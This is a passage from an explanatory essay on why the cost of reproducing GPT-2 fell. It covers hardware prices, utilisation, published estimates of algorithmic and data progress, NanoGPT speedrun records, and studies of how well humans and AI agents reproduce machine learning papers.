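Much of this work has to be redone when the hardware changes. Karpathy's nanochat, for instance, uses FlashAttention 3 on the H100 and related GPUs, but according to *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* it falls back on PyTorch's standard attention code on others.

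### Why these gains run out

A run that achieves 41% utilisation could become at most 2.4 times cheaper through better use of the same chips, because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. Reaching MegaScale's 55% would make it only 1.3 times cheaper. Savings from lower precision are also limited, since a number needs at least one bit.

The gains therefore depend heavily on how bad the software was at the start. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes a guess that optimising a hastily written program for fixed hardware might make it 20 times faster, while starting some months later, after others had made the easy improvements, might make it three times faster.

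Software improvements can add little speed when the starting code is already well optimized. The NanoGPT speedrun began in 2024 with code that already had fused operations and FlashAttention. Gundlach had AI models estimate the FLOP behind each record and concluded that only about a factor of 1.1 of the total speed-up came from anything other than reducing FLOP. For comparison, switching to a newer version of PyTorch made the run 9% faster in 2024, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

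Large companies keep paying for such work because it lets them train models that would otherwise be impractical. A big model doesn't fit in one GPU's memory, so developers have to spread it over many, and the more GPUs they use, the more time goes into moving data between them. Gundlach describes much of the work on attention and on dividing a model among GPUs as enabling larger models rather than directly cutting costs.

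This also explains why utilisation in large runs has risen so little. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that achieves 60% utilisation, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because the connections between them can't keep up. Its engineers raise utilisation back to 60%. The company now has a bigger model, but despite the engineers' improvements its utilisation is no higher than before.

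The example also shows how easily an estimate can count one gain twice. An analyst who credits the company with the extra chips and then adds a 1.5-fold software improvement overstates how much computing took place. Gains from lower precision can also be counted twice. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a switch to 8 bits can count as faster hardware or better software, but not both.

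A student training a small model on one GPU benefits from fused operations and faster attention, which now come with free software and take no special skill to use, but gets little from the work on connecting thousands of chips.

### Hardware and rental prices

Chip improvements have no such near limit, but they arrive slowly. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys 30% more FLOP each year, or 6.3 times as many over seven years. The GPT-2 runs fit this well, since at the $3 per GPU-hour that Karpathy paid in January 2026, an H100 offered 6.3 times as many operations per dollar as the 2019 TPU board. The match is this close partly by luck, because rents vary a good deal between providers.

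The rent for the same chip has fallen more slowly. Karpathy's machine with eight H100s cost $28 an hour in July 2024 and $24 in October 2025, a drop of about 12% a year, and it still cost $24 in early 2026. Changing chips saved more. Vergnes rented eight B200s in 2026 for about $23 an hour, slightly less than Karpathy paid for H100s. NVIDIA rates the B200 at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 16-bit arithmetic, 2.3 times the H100's peak, so each dollar bought about 2.4 times as many operations at peak speed.

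Individuals paid these prices for particular runs, so they are not a market index, and they would miss a rise or fall between the dates. The type of contract can affect the price more than the year does. A two-hour nanochat run costs $48 at the normal price and $15 at the spot price, a threefold gap equal to more than four years of hardware progress at 30% a year.

Rents can also rise when demand for chips exceeds supply, and any increase adds to what the student pays. If the H100 machine went back to $28 an hour, the $73 run would cost $85. Published improvements in training methods remain available even when rents rise.

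Cheaper hardware alone would not have made training GPT-2 affordable for a student. With the 2019 method and utilisation, the 6.3-fold fall in the price per FLOP would have cut the cost from $43,000 to about $6,800, which is 20 times a budget of $336, enough to rent one GPU for a week. The 3.6-fold gain in utilisation would have cut it further to about $1,900, still more than five times that budget. The rest of the fall to $73 came from a method that needed far fewer FLOP.

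### Why the totals for GPT-2 differ

Published estimates of the total improvement since GPT-2 include 600 times, 707 times and 75 times. They measure different things.

| Estimate | What fell | Period | Held fixed | Allowed to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, 600 times | rental price | 2019 to January 2026 | GPT-2's CORE score | chips, rents, software, method, data |
| Whitfill, 707 times | running time | 2019 to early 2026 | the hardware and GPT-2's level of performance | software, method, data |
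| Gundlach, 75 times | rental price | 2019 to July 2024 | the size of the model and roughly its performance | chips, rents, software, method, data |

Karpathy's and Gundlach's figures differ mainly because they end at different dates. Gundlach stops at the $672 run, and Karpathy continues to the $73 run, which was 9.2 times cheaper. Karpathy also starts from $43,008 instead of Gundlach's $50,000, which makes the drop to $672 a factor of 64. Multiplying 64 by 9.2 gives 589, which Karpathy rounds to 600.

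Parker Whitfill's figure is harder to classify because accounts of it conflict. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, described it in one note as a speed-up on fixed hardware that includes gains from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention. In a later note, METR (2026) reported a fall of about 700 times in the computation required, and added that the financial cost had fallen further because computing had become cheaper. These descriptions are not equivalent, because a speed-up includes gains from better hardware utilisation, which does not reduce the FLOP required. The table uses the first description because it is more specific.

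Karpathy's roughly 600-fold saving includes a 6.3-fold saving from hardware. On fixed hardware, his figure falls to about 94-fold, which is much further from 707. If the price of training the full-size GPT-2 had fallen by both 707 and 6.3 times, it would be about $10, but the cheapest run in the nanochat contest cost $40.

The two estimates probably differ because they are for different models. METR's later note applies the 700-fold figure to NanoGPT, the contest to match the smallest GPT-2 on a single measure of loss, while Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on 22 tests. The contest's running time had fallen by a factor of 31 by March 2026. Karpathy's time for the larger model fell only from 24 hours to 3.04, a factor of 7.9. Gundlach also estimates that better data, and better use of it, gave about a 10-fold saving for the smallest GPT-2 but only a 3- to 4-fold saving for the largest.

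Gundlach's figures for the small model are about 30 times from the contest, 10 times from data and 2.25 times from utilisation before 2024. Multiplied together, they give 675, close to Whitfill's 707. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the utilisation factor comes from the large model and would double with the corrected H100 peak. Still, it makes 707 believable for the contest's narrow target. Karpathy's 600 is the better guide to the price of matching GPT-2 on a broad set of tests.

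## How much of the saving comes from better training methods and data

The price of training GPT-2 fell from $43,000 to $73 over seven years. Cheaper hardware and better utilisation together explain a factor of about 23. The remaining factor of about 26, or about 1.6 times a year, came from methods and data that reach the same score with fewer FLOP.

Researchers' estimates of this kind of gain across many models range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year. Much of the spread comes from differences in what they measured, especially the size of the training runs and whether they counted improvements in data.

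### The least computation for a fixed score

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a training method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. To track it, researchers pick a score and find the run each year that reached it with the fewest FLOP. Chip prices and utilisation don't affect the measure, because it counts operations rather than dollars or hours.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet, the best network of 2012 at labelling ImageNet photographs. They retrained these networks, mostly from open-source code. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. The computation required fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, halving about every 16 months.

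Over the same seven years, Moore's law (here, a doubling of operations per dollar every two years) would have made computing 11 times cheaper. The two gains multiply, so if hardware had kept to Moore's law, matching AlexNet in 2019 would have cost about 1/484 of the 2012 price.

OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown worked, also listed faster falls in the computation needed for other tasks. A translation model beat an earlier one with 61 times less computation after three years, or 3.9 times less per year. The game-playing program AlphaZero matched its predecessor with 8 times less computation after one year. A rerun of OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, needed 5 times less after three months. That pace would give a 625-fold gain in a year, but an annual rate can be misleading when it is based on a short period just after a breakthrough, because the first version of a system often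 has a lot of waste that its developers can remove quickly.

This method can measure savings only after somebody has reached the score, so it leaves out the work of first making the result possible. Hernandez and Brown thought that work usually involved more conceptual progress than the later savings. The method also counts only the final training run. These omissions matter to anyone estimating what the progress cost, though not much to a student copying a published recipe.

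### Estimating a rate from hundreds of language models

Few language models from different years have trained to exactly the same score, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted a formula to 231 of them. The models dated from 2012 to 2023, and their scores came from three standard collections of text. The starting point was a scaling law, which predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text:

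loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two terms shrink.

To account for progress, Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D in the formula by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year. A newer model then behaves like an older one with more parameters and more text. They tested about 90 versions of the formula on models they had left out of the fitting and chose one that predicted those well. It estimated that the computation needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. People usually round this to eight months, which means the computation needed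 falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁰ FLOP in 2022 would reach the same loss as one of 7.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP in 2020.

According to Epoch AI, more computation and data accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models over the period, and new algorithms accounted for the rest.

The formula assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objected that developers differ and that they choose how much data to use after learning how good their methods are. For example, a company with excellent methods might stop at a modest dataset because it is already ahead, while a weaker rival makes up the difference with far more text. Their models end up with similar losses, so extra text appears to hardly help in a statistical fit, and improvements that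 came from more text are attributed to better methods.

There is some sign of this in the numbers. Experiments that hold the method fixed give a β of about 0.37, so doubling the data removes 23% of the third term. The fit by Ho and colleagues gave about 0.04, so doubling removes less than 3%. The estimated rate of progress in using data has β in its denominator, so replacing 0.04 with 0.37 would cut the exponential growth rate about ninefold, lowering yearly progress from about 2.5 times to 1.1 times.

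Whitfill offered this only as a first pass, since the two values of β could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues had attributed the difference to the size of the models in their data. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, if the companies with the best methods also have the largest datasets. In Whitfill's simulations, a true gain of 45% a year could appear as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the bias. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, later called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

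A later estimate avoids part of the problem. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 standard tests, into a single scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Llama models from Meta. The models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in the amount of computation, so the comparison shows what computation alone achieves. Whatever improvement computation does not explain counts as progress in methods and data:

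yearly factor = e^(capability gained per year at fixed computation ÷ capability gained per unit of log computation)

The first quantity was 0.297 and the second averaged 0.168 across three families of four models each, which gives a factor of about 6 a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The Llama 2 family alone gives 4, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20, because capability rose less steeply with computation in that family. Ho and colleagues could not explain why.

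Agreement between headline rates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month halving with a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, of about 4 times a year, and with a third estimate of about 3 times. The third estimate is based on the falling price of running finished models, not training them, so it doesn't directly confirm the other two.

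### Gains that grow with the size of the run

A fit across hundreds of models gives a rate of improvement but does not show which inventions produced it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify those inventions by experiment. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much more computation the models then needed to reach the same loss.

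Most of the tested changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, they made a small modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the standard design before 2017. Multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7. The improvements overlap, so multiplying savings from separate papers will overestimate the total.

Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from other studies for three improvements they had not tested: about 3 times for better data, 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 times for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. That brought the total to 76 times, while the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implied about 22,000 times over roughly the same period.

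Most of the gap probably arises because some savings are scale-dependent, meaning they grow as a run uses more computation. The largest of these came from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and nearly all language models since. An LSTM reads one token at a time and must compress what it has read into a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can access each earlier token directly through attention.

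Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs at a series of sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach 4.4, which takes a larger run. Epoch AI quotes slightly lower figures from an earlier version of the study, 6.3 times at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. By those figures, each tenfold increase in computation multiplied the Transformer's advantage by about 2.6.

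The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a rule for dividing computation between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with more computation to spend most of it on larger models and comparatively little on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found, in work known as Chinchilla after their model, that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. The two rules give similar answers for small runs but diverge for large ones, so the correction saves most in the largest runs.

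Extending the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, gives these savings relative to an LSTM:

| Change | Saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer planned by the 2020 rule | 352 times |
| From the 2020 rule to the 2022 rule | 3.7 times |
| Everything else included in the total | 2.6 times |
| All together | 3,360 times |

For small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods gave a total saving of only about 20 times over the 11 years, or 1.3 times a year, compared with 2.1 times a year for the large runs. The saving for small runs was less than that from Moore's law, which would give a factor of 32 in ten years.

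When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, algorithmic progress can appear to continue without any new inventions. Suppose that nobody invents anything after the Transformer but training budgets keep growing. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM would widen every year, and an analyst who compared new models with LSTMs would report steady progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this as mistaking the growing benefit of one algorithm for a series of new ones. Gundlach and colleagues give an example with mixture-of-experts models trained on ever larger budgets. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they remain twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout.

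The headline result's weak point is that it extends a line across about five orders of magnitude, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. LSTMs have also had less tuning at large sizes than Transformers, and better settings could narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slope by 25% in each direction and found that the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total, but that doesn't test whether the lines stay straight. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and they think better data and untested inventions might explain the gap. The yearly difference is modest, since a 22,000-fold gain over the same 11 years is 2.5 times a year.

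One GPU running for a week at 30% utilisation supplies about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which lies between the small and large runs in this study. Interpolating between the two totals on logarithmic scales gives a saving of about 700 times since 2012 for a run of that size, or 1.8 times a year. Most of that saving comes from the switch to Transformers, which a student reproducing GPT-2 can't count because GPT-2 was already a Transformer. The remaining savings since 2019 come mostly from smaller improvements to methods and data.

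### What 77 speedrun records show

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest to match the smallest GPT-2's loss on eight H100s, is the best record of those smaller improvements. Each entry comes with its code, and often with the paper that inspired it. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people submitted 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR went through every record with the help of an AI model and sorted the ideas by where they came from:

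| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library without much change | FlashAttention 3 | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work | Shortcuts between distant layers, borrowed from an older network design | 3.0 times |
| Invented in the contest | The Muon training algorithm | 1.6 times |

The factors multiply to about 32 rather than 31 because of rounding. Most of the speed-up therefore came from applying existing ideas. The contest started from code that reproduced a 2019 model, and its early entrants brought that code up to date. Only one of the first 20 records, up to January 2025, used an idea invented in the contest, compared with about a third of the later ones.

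Much of the work was also fairly simple. METR judged that ideas needing little or moderate expertise produced about 21x of the 31x speedup. Switching to FlexAttention, a ready-made attention library, made training 30% faster, and the entrant mainly had to move the code over to it.

Muon was the most important exception. Ordinary training algorithms set the size of each parameter's update separately. Muon updates a whole table of parameters together and evens out the update so that a few strong directions don't dominate. Developers later used it to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese models, which shows that an idea from a contest on tiny models can work at the frontier.

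A 31-fold gain in 22 months is 6.5 times a year, much faster than the progress that Gundlach and colleagues found in small runs. The rate was high because the entrants were using up a backlog of improvements that researchers had been publishing since 2019. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2, the same gain comes to 1.6 times a year. METR cites two separate analyses, by Whitfill and by Gundlach, that put the fall in FLOP at 1.6 to 1.7 times a year.

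The remaining 26-fold fall in GPT-2's price gives the same rate as the 77 records. The match is partly luck, because the fall in price also reflects better training text, while the records all used the same collection of web text, FineWeb.

Several features of the contest make it a poor guide to progress in general:

- It records only the ideas that worked. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) shows how much searching a small gain can take. In a related contest that counts training steps, two AI agents carried out about 10,000 runs, using around 14,000 GPU-hours, and lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. Human entrants pay for their searching too, and METR estimates very roughly $2,500 of labour for each further 1%.
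- The model has only about 124 million parameters. Some tricks work only at that size, and large models have problems that never arise in a one-minute run.
- Everyone aims at the same number, so entrants can tune their settings to this exact test.

The first limit doesn't affect the price of a copy, since the winning code is free to download. The second matters less for a student than for a large company, because the student's runs are small too. But the student can't assume that a 31-fold saving on this target will carry over to another one.

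### Better training text

Comparing datasets is harder than comparing methods. A model's loss depends on which text it has to predict, so losses on two datasets don't show which one a model learns more from. Patel and Han (2026) avoided this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by scoring every model on the same ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

Researchers took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of these recipes and datasets, with budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The oldest recipe was GPT-2's and the newest was OLMo 2's, a predecessor of Olmo 3. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, resembled GPT-2's training text and held about 9 billion tokens. The newest, UltraFineWeb, drew on a far larger web scrape and used a trained filter to predict which pages would improve a model.

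At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and the 2025 recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two savings were independent, using both would cut it by a factor of about 44. The measured gain from using both was a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Taken at face value, this means the newest recipe increases the saving by only about a quarter for a student who already has the newest data.

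Patel and Han nonetheless describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a fixed amount for each recipe and each dataset accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. But that result applies to scores at one budget, and the joint saving in computation is more useful for estimating a price. The joint saving shows the same kind of overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found among improvements to methods.

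Which data is best also depends on the test. The Pile, a dataset with many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer programs, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to their tests, which use the kind of ordinary English found on web pages. The Pile could have beaten OpenWebText on a programming test. Some data therefore looks better because it more closely resembles the test.

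The advantage of better data may shrink in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP in which most older web datasets came within a factor of three of one another, although the researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Patel and Han suggest that a large model can absorb a lot of poor text, while a small one has little capacity to spare for it. They add that strict filtering leaves so little text that a long run has to go over it many times. If they are right, better data helps students more than large companies, the opposite of the pattern for Transformers. The question remains open because better data could also make models improve faster as they grow.

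Patel and Han also point out that many of the better methods keep big runs from failing, a benefit that savings in FLOP don't measure.

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also gives data most of the credit, but sees signs that methods have begun to contribute more. Examples include Muon, DeepSeek's new form of attention, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score. But the effects of methods and data are mixed even in reinforcement learning, which only started to work well once ordinary training had produced models good enough to succeed at some of the tasks.

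The biggest savings from data can come from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training computation. The 3% excludes the computation needed to train BERT first.

### Why modest scores became far cheaper

If small training runs become only about 1.6 times more efficient each year, the computation needed for a modest test score has fallen surprisingly fast. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to find the least computation that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, on a scale where guessing earns 0.

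Among the major developers, the training compute needed to pass fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2, the first model to pass, to about 2.5 × 10²¹ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which used the least. Including smaller developers, it fell close to 8,000-fold. The dataset covers two and a half years, so even the 50-fold figure implies that it fell by a factor of at least 4.8 a year.

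Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Gundlach and colleagues changed the training method while keeping the size of the run fixed, and measured the effect on loss. Mertens and colleagues chose a test score and found the cheapest model that reached it by any means, including better data, distillation and training on questions similar to those in the test.

Estimates of the saving depend heavily on the choice to track whichever model reaches a threshold with the least computation. Among models from major developers, after allowing for developer, release period and computation, those at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. With so much variation, the minimum tends to fall as more models come out, even if the typical model doesn't improve. The starting point can also exaggerate the fall, because the first model to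 pass a threshold may have used far more computation than it needed.

Average progress was much slower. Mertens and colleagues estimate that improvements shared across the field produced a 7.5-fold saving between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. Even that rate is uncertain, because their regression puts the saving at 7.8-fold by the middle of the period, with no further progress afterwards.

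Mertens and colleagues also undercount computation, because the usual six FLOP per parameter per token leaves out what went into any stronger model that helped with the training. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what was left to imitate the original. The 50-fold figure compares this last stage with the full training of Flan-UL2, so it applies only to someone who can download the larger model instead of starting from random parameters.

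The 8,000-fold figure deserves less weight than the 50-fold one. Mertens and colleagues attribute the 50-fold fall in roughly equal parts to progress shared across the field and to techniques particular to each company, but they mention the 8,000-fold figure without naming the model or breaking down the saving. If that comparison also started from Flan-UL2, the model that used the least compute took about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could do in 15 hours for about $30.

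More computation explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models, so modest scores can be cheap to reach even when top scores are very expensive.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest rates, 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It also follows the most efficient models at each date, and it includes gains from post-training, the training stages after a model has learned to predict text. Anson Ho's best guess, with post-training included, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

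| Estimate | What it measures | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | methods, in runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3 |
| Patel and Han | methods and data, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.6 |
| NanoGPT speedrun, spread over seven years | time to a fixed loss on fixed hardware | 1.6 |
| Hernandez and Brown | computation to match AlexNet | 1.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | methods, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2.1 |
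| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | computation for a fixed loss, across 231 models | 2.8 |
| Mertens and colleagues | average progress shared by all developers | about 3.5 |
| Mertens and colleagues | cheapest model from a major developer at a modest score | at least 4.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | computation for a fixed level of capability, across many tests | 6 |
| MIRI | most efficient models at each date, with post-training | 16–60 |

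The rates near 1.6 are the best supported for a student who trains a small model from random parameters on public text, because they come from runs of about that size and recipes anyone can download. These rates assume that the original result used reasonably modern methods. Somebody reproducing an LSTM from 2015 would save much more by switching to a Transformer. A student who may also use the outputs of stronger models, or choose data to suit the test, could see costs fall severalfold each year, though whoever trained the stronger model would have paid part of the cost.

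## The human time a reproduction takes, with and without AI agents

The student-week test gives a student 40 hours to get the program working, however cheap the computing is. The best evidence on whether 40 hours is enough comes from researchers who tried to reproduce published results, often without the original code. Since 2025, researchers have also tested how much of this work AI agents can do.

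### Why repeating takes less time than discovering

Much research time goes into ideas that fail. In interviews METR reported in July 2026, two entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun, who had set 25 of its 82 records between them, said they had spent most of their time on failed ideas. One estimated tinkering for about 20 hours before seeing the first sign of the gain behind a single record. Once an idea worked, turning it into a record was usually quick, and one late record took ten minutes.

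Someone who reproduces a record result skips the approaches that failed and, even without the code, knows roughly what score to expect. Knowing the score makes mistakes easier to recognise. If a new type of network labels 70% of test photographs correctly, its inventor can't tell whether the idea is weak or the program has a bug. Someone reproducing the work, who knows that the original reached 85%, will suspect a bug and keep looking.

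METR also had a language model estimate the hours of work behind each record from its code and the discussion around it. By its estimates, an improvement invented for the contest took about eight times as much effort per 1% of speed-up as one imported from elsewhere. That figure is rough, since on the six records whose entrants gave their own estimates, the model's total was 37% below theirs. Three of those six drew on outside papers, and they took about as long per 1% of speed-up as the other three.

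Copying also takes start-up time. One entrant spent about 70 hours on a first record, mostly learning how the program and the submission process worked. A student new to a piece of software could likewise spend the whole week learning it.

Public software now does some of the work that used to slow reproductions. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts to reproduce 255 published methods without looking at the original code. Many papers gave a formula for the loss but not for its gradient, which training needs. Deriving the gradient by hand could be hard, and the results didn't match the paper's. PyTorch now calculates gradients automatically. Raff did better than average on papers that needed a GPU, and suspects this was because of PyTorch and similar libraries.

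### What papers leave out

Authors write papers mainly for colleagues who already know the field, so they omit a lot that a newcomer needs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, sort the missing knowledge into three types, which they take from the sociologist Harry Collins:

| Type | Example | How to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | A component that the authors borrowed from earlier work and changed slightly | Read the code of the papers they cite |
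| Somatic (learned by practice) | Recognising from a training log that something is wrong | Run the program, watch what happens and correct it |
| Collective | The field's usual way of preparing a standard dataset | Compare many programs by different people |

Gaps like these forced Leahy and Karpathy to guess at details when they copied GPT-2 and the 1989 digit reader.

Li and colleagues built an AI agent system, PaperRepro, that tries to recover all three types. On 40 recent papers, its programs' performance differed from that of the official programs by 10.04% on average. Adam Mickiewicz University allows its students about the same margin, but it is loose by research standards because a new method often beats the previous one by only a few percent. PaperRepro could also copy from the published code of related papers, so the result doesn't show how much an agent can recover from one paper's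 text.

### How often people fail

Raff reproduced 162 of the 255 papers, or 63.5%. A paper counted as reproduced if Raff's own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and newer ones were neither easier nor harder to reproduce.

The attempts had no deadline, and the longest successful one took four and a half years, on and off, so a student with one week would probably complete far fewer reproductions. One person made all the attempts and had more experience with some topics than others.

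Raff didn't record why each attempt failed, but remembers unclear notation, missing steps and unstated settings that looked minor but mattered a lot. Asking the authors seemed to help. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers and reproduced 22 of the 26 whose authors replied, but only one of the other 24. The replies may not explain the whole difference. Raff notes that a reply could also have made it more tempting to keep trying, and authors may be readier to answer questions about work that holds up.

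Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, allowed 40 hours of focused work per paper, the same as the student-week test. They chose 30 of the most cited AI papers from 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight needed data or hardware that they couldn't get, among them the 2016 paper on AlphaGo. They attempted the other 22:

| What the original authors had shared | Papers | Fully reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed or no result |
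|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

Having some of the code mattered much more than having good code. Poor documentation, missing parts and unclear version numbers did not prevent success, but problems with data did. In five cases the dataset online differed from the one in the paper, and in four the authors hadn't explained how they split the data for training and testing. Gundersen and colleagues could not reproduce any paper with either problem. Missing settings made no clear difference, although Raff found that they did. Gundersen and colleagues' sample of 22 papers is too small to settle that disagreement.

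Gundersen and colleagues completed every experiment in only three papers, and ran out of their 40 hours before finishing 12 others. Completing every experiment is a stricter standard than the student-week test, which requires one result and allows any method. A student who can't work out how a paper's network was trained can use a newer network.

Large-scale work was the hardest to reproduce. Raff had access to a computer cluster but never reproduced a paper that needed one, and suggests that the details of running a cluster may be part of the difficulty. If so, cheaper training also saves human time. Leahy had to learn to run a machine with 512 TPU cores, while nanochat's script needs only one GPU.

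### Agents in 2025

Agents did poorly in the first large tests. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce 20 papers from a 2024 machine learning conference without the authors' code. It divided the work into 8,316 small requirements and scored each attempt by the weighted share it met. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. This score includes partial credit, so it does not mean that the agent reproduced a fifth of the papers.

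Experts did better but were also far from reproducing the papers in full. On three of the papers, people with machine learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting the best of three attempts, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. They also had clarifications from the papers' authors, which an ordinary reader would lack.

The agents were better at writing code than at getting results from it. On a version of the test that graded only the code, o1 scored 43.4%. In the full test, the agents' submitted programs ran for an average of five and a half minutes of the 12 hours allowed, so most can't have done much training.

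Zhao and colleagues tested a narrower skill. They gave agents the code for one NanoGPT speedrun record and asked for the next, in 19 separate tasks. The score was the share of the human improvement that the agent recovered:

share recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

If the record had fallen from ten minutes to eight, an agent that reached nine scored 50%. Some agents received hints, which ranged from an outline of the new code to a short paper explaining the change. Agents based on models such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 generally fell short of the next record even with detailed hints. At that time, the agents often couldn't turn a correct description into working code.

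### Agents in 2026

Agents have improved a lot since then, especially at running existing code. CORE-Bench, a test of that skill, no longer separates the best models because they pass nearly all of it. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore included papers whose authors had released less material.

They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and fixed one number from each as the target. It came from the cheapest experiment that supported the paper's main claim, and no target needed more than an estimated 96 hours on one H100 GPU. Four agents tried each paper once. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked the logs and outputs to see whether the agent had really produced the number. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best overall:

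| What the paper's authors released | Share of NeurIPS 2025 papers | Reproduced by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best rate of any agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained parameters | 33% | 14 of 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 44% | 9 of 33 | 27% |
| No code | 13% | 4 of 33 | 15% |

The remaining 10% of papers either had no experiment or relied on material that outsiders couldn't get. Weighting DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results by the shares in the table gives a success rate of about 30% for a typical eligible paper. The numbers in each row are small, and only the gap between the top and bottom rows is unlikely to be due to chance.

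These rates probably understate what the best agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. They also had no human attempts for comparison. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent carried out the right experiment but missed the target number. Chance, different hardware or an error in the paper being reproduced could explain some of those misses.

Runs rarely failed for lack of computing. The average failed run used 29% of its computing allowance. Runs on the most expensive papers used only 6.2% of theirs, and one of those 48 runs succeeded. The most common mistake, made in 63 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper. The successful runs mostly used the authors' program, and when the agent had to rebuild something, it tested that part first.

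The average run cost $12.21, including GPU time at $2 an hour, and each success cost $66 on average. A student with $336 could easily afford that. But the average covers both easy and hard papers, and five agent runs on a hard paper might all fail.

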